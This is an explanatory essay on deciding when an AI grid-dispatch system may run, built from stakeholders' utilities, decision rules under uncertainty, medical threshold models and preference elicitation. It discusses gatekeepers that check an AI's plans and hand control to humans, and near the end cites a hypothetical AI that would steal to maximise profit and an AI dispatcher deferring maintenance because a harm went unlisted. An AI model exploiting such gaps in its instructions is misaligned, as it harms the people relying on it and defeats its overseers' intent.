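# Governing AI risk from stakeholders' stated preferences over outcomes

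## What the approach asks of stakeholders and what it leaves to the system

Preference-based risk governance is a way to decide when an AI system may run, and when people or other software should restrict it or take over from it. It starts with stakeholders, the people who run the system, depend on it or would suffer if it failed. They state how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and a decision rule uses their answers to determine whether to permit, restrict or refuse the system's operation. Most of the method comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The approach is attractive to regulators because stakeholders can judge outcomes without technical knowledge. A hospital director, for example, can judge how bad a power cut would be without understanding the software that might cause one. People disagree about what the rule needs besides these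 judgements.

### A decision about a power grid

Suppose a regional grid operator has to decide whether an AI system may dispatch power, which means continuously choosing which power stations run and at what output. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, as cited by the U.S. Department of Energy, defines "economic dispatch" as running power stations to produce energy at the lowest cost while still serving customers reliably. Electricity is hard to store at large scale, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and mistakes can spread quickly.

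Companies already face versions of this decision. In July 2026 the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI platform for its 10-gigawatt hydropower, wind and solar base in Sichuan. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the platform handles dispatch as well as forecasting, monitoring and market trading. A manager told Xinhua that analysing river inflow and planning operations now takes about ten minutes, down from one to two hours. PJM, a regional transmission organisation (RTO) in the eastern United States, is more cautious. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), lists outage planning and forecasting among the uses he wants for AI, but rules out autonomous operation of the grid. He also reports that a PJM board member asked the meeting how the industry should balance risk against value when "reliability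 is not negotiable".

Three outcomes are enough to set up the problem. An outcome is a result of running the system that stakeholders can recognise and value. The AI system may work as intended, making power cheaper at the usual reliability. The operator may not deploy it, leaving human dispatchers to work with their present tools. Or the AI system may cause a blackout. For scale, the blackout of 28 April 2025 left Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people, without electricity, and engineers took around 17 hours to restore the last supplies, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

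The list is crude. Grids under human control also black out, so "not deployed" doesn't guarantee power, and a stakeholder assigning a value to that outcome has to allow for the ordinary risk of a blackout. A real list would also include local outages, price spikes and near misses. Someone who knows something about grids has to draw it up.

### Utilities from choices among lotteries

Allowing the AI system means accepting a lottery, which in decision theory is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes a lottery in braces, with each outcome next to its probability, so a coin toss for $100 or nothing is {$100, 0.5; $0, 0.5}. If a year of AI dispatch carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blackout and otherwise goes well, the operator faces {works as intended, 0.999; blackout, 0.001}. If the operator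 refuses the system, the outcome is certain to be "not deployed".

A ranking of the outcomes does not settle whether deploying AI dispatch is better than not deploying it. If a stakeholder ranks "works as intended" first, "not deployed" second and the blackout last, we could score these 3, 2 and 1. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of a blackout, AI dispatch then averages 2.98, which is higher than the 2 for not deploying it. But the scores 3, 2 and −1,000 represent the same ranking, and with them AI dispatch averages about −7. Decision theorists call such scores ordinal utilities, and their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with a similar example.

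The ranking doesn't show how much worse a blackout is than going without the AI system, compared with how much better a working system would be. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring such differences by asking about gambles. The stakeholder imagines a choice between "not deployed" for certain and a gamble in which the AI system works with probability *p* and otherwise blacks out the region. She takes the gamble at *p* = 1, refuses it at *p* = 0, and is indifferent at some value in between, say 0.999.

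If we assign the regional blackout a value of 0 and the working system a value of 1, the gamble she finds exactly as good as "not deployed" is worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999, so "not deployed" is also worth 0.999. These values are utilities, numbers for how good an outcome is to someone, on a scale that makes such probability-weighted averages meaningful. The average is the gamble's expected utility. She can value any other outcome in the same way. For a one-hour outage in a single town, she would look for the gamble between the working system and the regional blackout that she finds just as good.

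The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Multiply all three utilities by 1,000 and subtract 999, and "not deployed" moves to zero while every preference stays as it was:

| Outcome | Utility, blackout at 0 | Utility, "not deployed" at 0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Not deployed | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackout | 0 | −999 | 999 |

The middle column of numbers is easier to read. Measured from "not deployed", a blackout is 999 times as bad as a working system is good. The last column reverses the sign to give a loss, where higher is worse. People who build risk scores usually work with losses. In general, if *u* describes someone's preferences, then so does *a* × *u* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Choices among lotteries therefore determine a person's utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

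Adding up utilities across stakeholders requires an assumption that goes beyond their answers to the gambles. A hospital director who cares enormously about both the blackout and the savings may settle on 0.999, and so may a man with his own generator who cares little about either. Their utilities are identical, and their answers don't show whose should count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory illustrates this with two travellers who give the same answers about three holidays, though one regards the best as a dream come true and the other as the best of a bad lot.

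### When the numbers exist

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that a person has utilities of this kind, and so chooses as if maximising expected utility, exactly when her preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. Completeness means that she can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her preferences, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence means that if she likes B at least as much as A, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both doesn't change that.

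All four axioms have critics. Completeness is a demanding assumption when outcomes are very different, because a stakeholder may have no view on how a day without power compares with a decade of slightly lower bills. For a power grid, though, the doubts about continuity and independence seem more pressing.

A stakeholder who says that reliability is not negotiable probably means that a blackout has a very large but finite loss, which the theory can handle. Taken literally, the remark violates continuity, because no saving would justify even a tiny chance of a blackout, and no finite loss could represent that. The usual reply to the literal reading is that many people insist they would never risk their lives for $10, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite a very small chance of death. Similarly, a grid operator that refused to trade any reliability for money could never stop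 buying spare capacity.

Independence is harder to defend as a description of what people want. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make and that violate it. Offered either $2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the certain $2,400. Offered either a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, they take the chance of $2,500. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who takes the certain $2,400 to take the 34% chance as well, and no set of utilities reproduces the choices these people make. A stakeholder who gives special weight to the step from no risk of an AI-caused blackout to a slight one may well answer in the same pattern, and if she does, no utilities an official writes down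 for her can represent her preferences.

### What the utilities leave open

For the stakeholder whose utilities are 1, 0.999 and 0, the operator's decision depends on the chance of a blackout, even though her utilities stay the same. If the chance is one in ten thousand, AI dispatch has an expected utility of 0.9999, which is higher than 0.999, so the operator should allow it. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected utility is 0.99 and the operator should refuse. The stakeholder did not supply this probability and most likely could not.

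Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not help here because it takes the probabilities as given, and in real choices they seldom are. In the encyclopedia's example, a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit must judge, even with good weather statistics for the region, how reliable they are and whether they apply to that day. Probabilities are harder to estimate for a power grid. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published a 49-member expert panel's final report on the Iberian blackout almost eleven months after the event. The panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators disconnecting in Spain. If explaining one blackout afterwards takes that much work, estimating beforehand how often a new kind of dispatcher would cause one is presumably no easier.

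Probabilities can be derived from preferences, but the method for doing so is distinct from the approach discussed here. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage distinguished outcomes, which people care about, from states of the world, which they are uncertain about and cannot control. On the grid, the states would include a heat wave, a failed generator or a flaw in the AI system's forecasts. Savage considered preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. He proved that if these preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads more likely.

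Savage's method infers a person's probabilities from her preferences among bets, but a stakeholder who has only said how bad a blackout would be hasn't expressed any such preferences. Even if she had, the probabilities would reflect her own beliefs. A hospital director may have the best available view of what a blackout does to a hospital, but her beliefs about how likely voltage oscillations are would be a poor basis for running a grid.

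The decision has two inputs. A preference model holds the stakeholders' utilities and any uncertainty about them. A world model supplies the possible outcomes of an action and their probabilities. It can be as simple as an estimate of how often blackouts occur or as detailed as a simulator of every line and generator. Some proposals give both inputs to a gatekeeper, a separate component that scores a system's planned behaviour and intervenes when the score crosses a limit. On a power grid, a gatekeeper might check each dispatch schedule before it took effect and pass control to human operators if the schedule looked too risky.

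### Three readings of one sentence

In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose a risk score called Cumulative Risk Exposure, derived from the mathematics of active inference, a theory of how agents perceive and act. They write that stakeholders using their framework "need only specify their preferences over system outcomes". They contrast this with theories of safe AI that depend on "massive amounts of data or describing arbitrarily complex world models". These include Guaranteed Safe AI, which would prove a system safe relative to a rigorous world model, and Yoshua Bengio's cautious "Scientist AI", which they note may need massive amounts of computing power.

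The sentence about stakeholders can support three different claims:

- Stakeholders need not describe the world.
- The decision rule needs no probabilities.
- The system needs no world model.

On the most natural reading of the approach, stakeholders don't have to describe the world, and the grid example mostly supports this. The hospital director answered a question about gambles without knowing what causes a blackout. But she needed a fair description of the outcome, because a one-hour blackout and a 17-hour blackout affect a hospital very differently. She also relied on whoever drew up the list of outcomes to include everything important.

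A decision rule that judges every option by its worst possible outcome doesn't need probabilities, though someone must still establish whether a blackout is possible at all. A rule that maximises expected utility does need them, as the two verdicts on AI dispatch showed. So does Cumulative Risk Exposure, at least in the form that Walters and colleagues tested, since they state that it is identical to time-discounted expected utility in their experiment.

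The rest of the paper does not support the claim that the system needs no world model, although the abstract's contrast with "arbitrarily complex world models" suggests it. The same abstract promises to account for uncertainty in "both world model and preference model", which presupposes a world model. The paper later finds "strong overlap" between its approach and the proposals it is set against, and recommends its mathematics as a language for building safety specifications into world models. In its test on simulated motorway traffic, each gatekeeper regularly ran 128 simulated futures in a setting it could observe completely. The simulator thus gave the gatekeepers a very good world model, and no stakeholder had to write it.

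Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others, so each needs its own test. The claim about stakeholders depends on which questions about outcomes people can answer. The claim about probabilities needs to be checked against each decision rule separately. Testing the claim about world models means examining what a risk score or a gatekeeper uses as input while it runs, and how much worse it performs with a cruder model.

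## Choosing a decision rule by how much it must know about the world

Some decision rules work without probabilities. Economists and statisticians proposed most of them around 1950 for people who know what might happen but cannot judge how likely it is. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa compared them in *Individual Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a chapter of their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). Each rule starts from a table with a row for every option, a column for every state of the world, and a utility in each cell.

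### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose the grid operator is considering AI dispatch in a single district, where a failure would cause only a local outage. It distinguishes two states. Either the system's forecasts are sound, or they contain a flaw that extreme weather would expose. Stakeholders have supplied these utilities, with "not deployed" at zero:

| Option | Forecasts sound | Forecasts flawed |
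|---|---|---|
| AI controls dispatch | 10 | −7 |
| AI advises trained staff | 5 | −3 |
| AI advises untrained staff | 4 | −4 |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 |

Under dominance, the least controversial rule, the operator rejects an option if another is better in every state. Advising untrained staff is worse than advising trained staff in both columns, so the operator can drop it. None of the other three options dominates another, so the operator needs a further rule to choose among them.

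Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, ranks options by their worst result. The worst results of the remaining options are −7, −3 and 0, so under this rule the operator should not deploy the system.

Leonard Savage's alternative, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its utility and the best utility available in that state. If the forecasts are sound, the best available utility is 10, so AI control has a regret of 0, advising trained staff 5 and non-deployment 10. If the forecasts are flawed, the regrets are 7, 3 and 0, respectively. The largest regrets are therefore 7, 5 and 10, so under this rule the operator should let the AI system advise trained staff.

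Leonid Hurwicz's 1951 rule takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best results. With a weight of 0.4 on the worst, AI control scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 7 = 3.2, advising trained staff scores 1.8 and non-deployment scores 0, so the operator should hand over control. If the weight is above about 0.56, the operator should choose advising trained staff instead, and if it is above 0.625, non-deployment.

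The same utilities thus support three different decisions. Stakeholders also have to supply Hurwicz's weight, in addition to their utilities. Luce and Raiffa suggest finding it by offering a choice between two options, one that yields 0 in one state and 1 in the other, and one that yields *x* in both. Someone who finds the two equally good puts a weight of 1 − *x* on the worst case.

Which rule suits an official may depend on the job. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) recommend maximin to people in charge of health, security or safety, and minimax regret to elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision after the fact. This advice makes sense for officials' careers, but it doesn't show that either rule serves the public well.

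### What goes wrong without probabilities

The standard objection to maximin is that it ignores how unlikely the worst case is. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a bet on the contents of a bag. If the bag holds a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, you pay a penny, and otherwise you receive a million pounds. A follower of maximin declines because they might lose the penny. A follower of maximin running the power grid would likewise refuse any AI system that could conceivably cause a blackout worse than any the present arrangement could cause, whether the chance was one in ten or one in ten billion. Making the system a thousand times safer would not change the decision unless it ruled out such a blackout entirely.

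If the table also lists a blackout under human dispatch, allowing and refusing the AI system have the same worst case, so maximin gives the operator no reason to prefer either. The decision therefore depends on whether the table includes the ordinary risk of a blackout in the value of "not deployed" or lists it separately.

Luce and Raiffa point out that maximin makes good sense against an opponent who will pick the most harmful state. An operator worried about sabotage faces something like that. The argument for maximin is weaker for weather and software bugs, because no opponent chooses when they occur.

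Minimax regret has a different weakness, which the statistician Herman Chernoff considered very serious. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose a vendor proposes AI control with the district's reserve power stations closed, worth 14 if the forecasts are sound and −20 if they are flawed. Its largest regret is 20, so the operator rejects it. But the proposal raises the best available result with sound forecasts to 14. The largest regret of advising trained staff therefore rises from 5 to 9, while the original AI control option stays at 7, so the operator now hands over control. Anyone who can add a reckless proposal to the agenda can shift the decision this way.

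Sometimes a new option should change someone's choice among the existing ones. Luce and Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon because he doesn't trust the steak. When the waiter mentions that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, which the diner detests, he switches to steak because only good restaurants tend to serve such dishes. The vendor's proposal might similarly be evidence that the vendor trusts its forecasts, but minimax regret would change the operator's choice even if the proposal provided no such evidence.

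Hurwicz's rule ranks options only by their best and worst results. In Luce and Raiffa's example with a hundred states, one option yields 0 in one state and 1 in the other ninety-nine, while a second option does the reverse. Both have a best result of 1 and a worst of 0, so they tie. Hurwicz defended this by arguing that someone who is completely ignorant has no reason to think ninety-nine states more likely than one, since the count only reflects how someone divided up the possibilities.

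The Laplace rule, or principle of insufficient reason, treats the states as equally likely and chooses the option with the highest average utility. Its recommendation can therefore depend on how the states are divided. In the district, AI control averages 1.5, advising trained staff 1 and non-deployment 0, so the operator hands control to the AI. If an engineer splits "forecasts flawed" into "flawed in heat waves" and "flawed in cold snaps", with the same utilities in both, the averages become −1.33, −0.33 and 0, and the operator refuses the system even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

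### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor looked for the source of these conflicts. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation that he published in a book in 1954, listed ten conditions that a reasonable rule might meet and checked four rules against them. All four meet six of the conditions:

- The rule ranks all the options (ordering).
- The labels of options and states don't matter (symmetry).
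- An option that is better in every state ranks higher (strong domination).
- The ranking doesn't jump when utilities change gradually (continuity).
- The zero and unit of the utility scale don't matter (linearity).
- Adding a dominated option leaves the ranking of the others alone (special row adjunction).

The four rules differ on the remaining conditions, as Luce and Raiffa report:

| Condition | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
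|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding any option leaves the ranking of the others alone (row adjunction) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same bonus for every option in one state changes nothing (column linearity) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing (column duplication) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either (convexity) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

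Column linearity is the least familiar of these. Suppose every option in the district brings an extra 10 if the forecasts are flawed, perhaps because the government would pay compensation whatever the operator chose. The worst results become 3 for AI control, 5 for advising trained staff and 0 for non-deployment. Under maximin, the operator switches from refusing the system to using it as an adviser, although the bonus doesn't depend on the decision.

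No rule meets all ten conditions. Milnor proved that the Laplace rule is the only one that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity, but it fails column duplication. Anyone writing a rule for AI systems therefore has to decide which condition to give up.

The uniqueness results also depend on which utilities are possible in each state. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of possible utilities in different states overlap. If every possible outcome in a heat wave is worse than every possible outcome in a mild summer, maximin compares options by their heat-wave results alone, but a rule that ignores heat waves and compares the worst results in mild summers satisfies the same axioms. An official who cites Milnor to defend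 maximin needs to check that the ranges overlap, since electricity demand and equipment failures may well make every heat-wave outcome worse than every mild-summer outcome.

A more recent result concerns the division into states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can be indifferent to how people divide up the states if it also meets four conditions he finds compelling. The proof needs three options with these utilities in three states:

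| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If splitting a state never matters, we can merge states 2 and 3 when comparing the first two options, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). They become (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are equally good because they differ only in how the states are labeled. Swapping the labels of states 1 and 3 turns the second option into the third, (2, 2, 1), so those two are also equally good. The first and third are then equally good by transitivity, provided that the presence of another option doesn't affect a comparison. Yet the third is better than the first in state 2 and equal elsewhere. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid the contradiction only by ignoring this advantage and treating the two as equally good, which is hard to defend.

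Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow had already found how restrictive such conditions are. Richard Pettigrew's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof that if preferences are transitive, respect a weak form of dominance, and don't depend on the labels or the division of states, then only the best and worst results of each option can matter. A reader plausibly concludes in a comment under the post that without probabilities, nobody has a principled way of weighting the cases in between.

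Luce and Raiffa describe a theorem that goes further. It applies to any rule that always selects something, respects dominance, ignores how the options are labelled, and satisfies suitable versions of row adjunction, column linearity and convexity. For any such rule, there is some fixed set of probabilities for the states under which every option the rule selects maximises expected utility. An operator who accepts those conditions is therefore acting as if it had probabilities, and may as well try to get good ones.

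### The threshold rule

If allowing the system can lead to only two results, success or one kind of harm, the operator needs a single probability. Let *B* be the benefit of success, meaning the utility of a working system minus the utility of not deploying it. Let *C* be the cost of harm, meaning the utility of not deploying the system minus the utility of the harm. If the probability of harm is *p*, allowing the system is better than refusing it by (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *C*. This is positive when *B* is greater than *p* × (*B* + *C*), so the operator should allow the system if

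*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the chance of harm at which allowing and refusing the system are equally good. It is 1/101, or about 0.0099, when *B* = 1 and *C* = 100, and about 0.001 when *C* rises to 1,000. The threshold does not depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale, because *B* and *C* are differences in utility and the unit cancels in the ratio.

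The stakeholder who was indifferent between "not deployed" and a gamble with a 0.999 chance of a working system had already given her threshold. Her utilities make *B* equal to 0.001 and *C* equal to 0.999, so the threshold is 0.001, the chance of a blackout in that gamble. The decision then depends on how someone else's estimate of the blackout probability compares with her threshold.

The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the treatment threshold to a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Their model has four utilities, for treating or not treating a patient who does or doesn't have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule as treating if the probability of disease exceeds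 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In the grid, a harmful AI system corresponds to the disease and refusal to the treatment. The medical *B* becomes the grid's *C*, the benefit of refusing a harmful system, and *H* becomes the grid's *B*, the harm of refusing a good one, so the threshold is again *B* / (*B* + *C*).

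In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of gathering more information. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease from the reliability and risks of a diagnostic test and the benefits and risks of treatment. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first in between. A grid operator could use a supervised trial as its test. The thresholds would then depend on the stakeholders' utilities and on how often a trial reveals a dangerous system.

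### Using thresholds to judge predictions

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin reversed the reasoning in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They used the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment to infer how the patient weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg illustrate this with prostate biopsies in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019). A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

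This ratio lets people compare ways of predicting harm. In the guide's hypothetical example, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a test detects 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, the test finds 40 cancers and causes 90 unnecessary biopsies. If finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies, those 90 biopsies offset 10 of the cancers found, leaving a net benefit of 30 cancers found. Biopsying everyone finds 100 cancers but causes 900 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero. For someone with a threshold of 5%, the ratio is 19 to 1, and biopsying everyone has a higher net benefit than the test, about 53 compared with 35. The best policy therefore depends on both the threshold and the test's error rates, and asking patients about their preferences would not reveal the error rates.

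The probability also has to be calibrated, which means that among cases with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% turn out badly. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The model still ranks the patients just as well, but a man whose risk is 40% hears that it is 4% and declines a biopsy he should have had. On the grid, with a limit of one in 1,000, a forecaster who puts the chance of a blackout at one in 5,000 when it is really one in 500 would get a dangerous system approved, even if they correctly ranked it as safer than its competitors. Checking probabilities this small takes a lot of data.

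### What else the limit can depend on

Let *q* be the chance that human dispatchers cause a blackout, and measure *B* and *C* from human dispatch without one. The operator should then allow the AI system if *p* is below (*B* + *q* × *C*) / (*B* + *C*). With *B* = 1, *C* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.001, the limit is about 0.002, twice the earlier limit. The limit now depends on *q*, a fact about human dispatchers that stakeholders' utilities don't include.

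The operator can avoid the second probability by asking stakeholders to value "not deployed" with its ordinary risks included. But then it relies on their beliefs about those risks, and if an analyst also adds *q*, the same blackouts count twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues found a related form of double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the very events that treatment is supposed to prevent. To avoid it, they take the disease as certain and compute a threshold for the event itself, equal to the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. If a drug causes serious side effects in 1% of patients and prevents 10% of heart attacks, and the two are equally bad, the threshold is a 10% risk of a heart attack. If the drug prevents 20% of heart attacks instead, the threshold falls to 5%. The threshold therefore depends on a fact about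 the world, how well the intervention works, as well as on people's values.

In practice people often set thresholds without asking anyone for utilities. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tested thresholds from 5% to 20%, which the researchers chose to be above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the point at which they thought it unreasonable not to intervene. Their range implies that a missed bleed is between 4 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, which is a wide range for a judgement about patients' interests.

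The same gap exists for AI systems. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone setting a pass mark for a language model should begin with the stakeholders' tolerance for risk. The paper demonstrates several statistical methods for turning a tolerated error rate into a pass mark, but leaves others to choose how to elicit that tolerance. One of its examples is a 5% tolerance for fabricated answers. If that 5% is treated as a threshold probability, it implies that a fabricated answer is 19 times as bad as a sound one is good. A stakeholder may find that ratio easier to dispute than the percentage.

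### Many possible outcomes

A single threshold stops working when harms differ in severity. Suppose a stakeholder values a working system at 1, "not deployed" at 0, a one-town outage at −20 and a regional blackout at −999. Two AI systems each have a 1% chance of causing harm. The first can cause only one-town outages. Its expected utility is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79, so the operator should allow it. One in five of the second system's failures would be a regional blackout. Its expected utility is 0.99 − 0.008 × 20 − 0.002 × 999, or about −1.17, so the operator should refuse it.

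The operator could still use a threshold for each system, based on the average loss from its failures. This average is 20 for the first system and about 216 for the second, which gives limits of about 4.8% and 0.46%. But the average depends on how often each kind of failure occurs, so utilities alone don't determine the limit. Treating every failure as a regional blackout would give a limit of 0.1% for both systems. That is cautious, but it would exclude the first system, which is worth having.

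In the general case, the operator needs the full expected utility of each option. With five outcomes and three options, this takes twelve probabilities, four per option, because the five for each option must sum to one. A gatekeeper that scores long plans must cover many more outcomes.

The rules therefore differ in what they require of stakeholders and of whoever studies the world:

| Rule | Stakeholders supply | Someone else has to know |
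|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A ranking of outcomes | The worst possible outcome of each option |
| Hurwicz | Utilities and a weight for the worst case | The worst and best possible outcomes of each option |
| Dominance | A ranking of outcomes | What each option leads to in each state |
| Minimax regret | Utilities | What each option leads to in each state |
| Threshold | Utilities of success, harm and not deploying | Also the probability of harm |
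| Expected utility | Utilities of all outcomes | Also the probability of every outcome under every option |

Minimax regret comes closest to needing only utilities. Maximin and dominance need even less, only a ranking. But minimax regret may not use utilities properly. Chernoff objected that nobody had shown that differences in utility measure regret. *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the broader objection that a number is a utility because of how it combines with probabilities to guide action. The stakeholder's 0.999 came from a gamble with stated probabilities, so it is not obvious what the number means in a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

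### The outcome that nobody listed

All six rules assume that someone has listed the outcomes. Luce and Raiffa require the list of states to be exhaustive, and the TU Delft slides recommend the Laplace rule to people who can list all the possibilities and are unlikely to be surprised. Few people who deploy a new kind of AI system are in that position. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) use a separate category, ignorance, for situations in which the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown, so that people cannot meaningfully specify even a plausible range, let alone probabilities.

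Leaving out a possible state or harm can reverse a decision, whether or not the rule uses probabilities. Suppose the district's operator forgot that an intruder might take over the AI dispatcher and cut off power for days. The utility of this state is −40 under AI control and −3 if trained staff check each instruction. With Hurwicz's weight of 0.4, adding the state lowers the score for AI control from 3.2 to −10, and having the AI advise trained staff becomes the best option. Under the threshold rule, suppose the limit is 0.001 and the estimated chance of the listed harm is 0.0005, so the operator believes the risk is half the limit. If an unlisted harm of the same severity has a chance of 0.002, the true total is 0.0025, or two and a half times the limit.

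Rules built on stated preferences typically fail by leaving out an outcome, because stakeholders can value only the outcomes that someone describes to them. The omission is hard to notice from the numbers because the listed probabilities have to sum to one. The missing outcome's probability ends up among the listed ones, most likely under "works as intended", and the system looks safer than it is. The first sign is usually an incident that reviewers cannot match to any listed outcome, after a period in which the risk estimates looked normal. Complaints from people whom nobody thought to consult are another sign, and they may come earlier.

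Adding a line for "something else" to the list of outcomes helps only a little. Stakeholders can't compare an undescribed outcome with a gamble, so whoever wrote the rule would have to guess both its utility and its probability. Reviewers can at least use the line to record unforeseen outcomes, and if the entries accumulate, that is a reason to extend the list and ask the stakeholders again.

The omission matters more when the AI system searches for the best-scoring plan. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a chief executive who tells a powerful AI system to maximise profits. A human manager would balance that instruction against norms such as not stealing. The AI system would steal if it calculated that it could avoid the legal consequences, because its instructions did not include that norm. Similarly, an AI dispatcher that minimises costs and avoids the listed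 outages might postpone generator maintenance year after year if nobody had thought to list worn-out equipment.

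## Eliciting preferences over outcomes

An operator is less likely to miss an outcome if it asks stakeholders what might happen before asking how bad it would be. A hospital director, for example, may mention that the pharmacy's refrigerators aren't on the backup generator, which no engineer had listed. An analyst then turns these suggestions into descriptions specific enough for people to judge, such as "no electricity anywhere in the region for 17 hours, on a winter weekday, without warning" rather than "blackout".

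Descriptions of outcomes should cover things people care about for their own sake. *Reliability, Resilience, and Alerts* (2025) asked 403 Americans to choose between pairs of self-driving cars that differed in four safety features. The way the car alerts its driver accounted for nearly two-thirds of the weight in their choices, far more than how often the driver had to take over, although that ranged from once to 1,000 times in five years. Crashes were not one of the four features, so someone who only wanted to avoid them had to guess how many each feature would prevent. The result therefore mixes people's values with their guesses about engineering.

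The operator must also choose whom to ask. An open consultation attracts people who already have strong views, and people who live nearby may not represent those at risk. For a grid, the sample should include people who depend on medical equipment at home, even if they are too few to show up in a random survey. Each respondent then answers questions about the outcomes, some asked in two ways to check for consistency. The analyst records a range wherever a respondent hesitates or contradicts herself. If she wavers between 0.998 and 0.9995, recording 0.999 hides a fourfold difference in the risk she would accept.

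### Four ways of asking

The gambles that gave the grid stakeholder her utilities are called standard gambles. An interviewer can use another to find her utility for a one-hour outage in a single town. She chooses between the outage and a gamble in which the AI system either works or blacks out the region. She prefers the gamble if the system works with probability 0.999, and the outage if that probability is 0.9. The interviewer narrows the range until she is indifferent, at 0.979. With the regional blackout at 0 and a working system at 1, the outage therefore has a utility of 0.979. Rescaling so that "not deployed" is 0, as before, gives 1,000 × 0.979 − 999 = −20.

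This calculation assumes that she takes the probabilities at face value. If she treats a 2.1% chance of a blackout as though it were 5%, the outage's true utility is −49. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe (1996) designed the trade-off method for people who distort probabilities or don't know them. The interviewer describes two options that depend on the same coin toss:

- Under the first option, heads brings a one-hour blackout and tails adds $20 to the household's bill.
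- Under the second, heads brings a longer blackout and tails adds only $10.

The interviewer lengthens the second blackout until the respondent is indifferent, say at five hours. The first option's blackout then becomes five hours too, and the interviewer repeats the question. Suppose she is now indifferent at eight hours. Write *L* for loss and *w* for whatever weight she gives to heads. Her first answer means that

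*w* × [*L*(5 hours) − *L*(1 hour)] = (1 − *w*) × [*L*($20) − *L*($10)].

Her second answer gives the same equation with *L*(8 hours) − *L*(5 hours) on the left. The two differences are therefore equal whatever *w* is, so going from one hour to five is exactly as bad as going from five to eight. The method works only for outcomes that come in degrees, such as hours or money, and an error in an early answer carries over into all the later ones.

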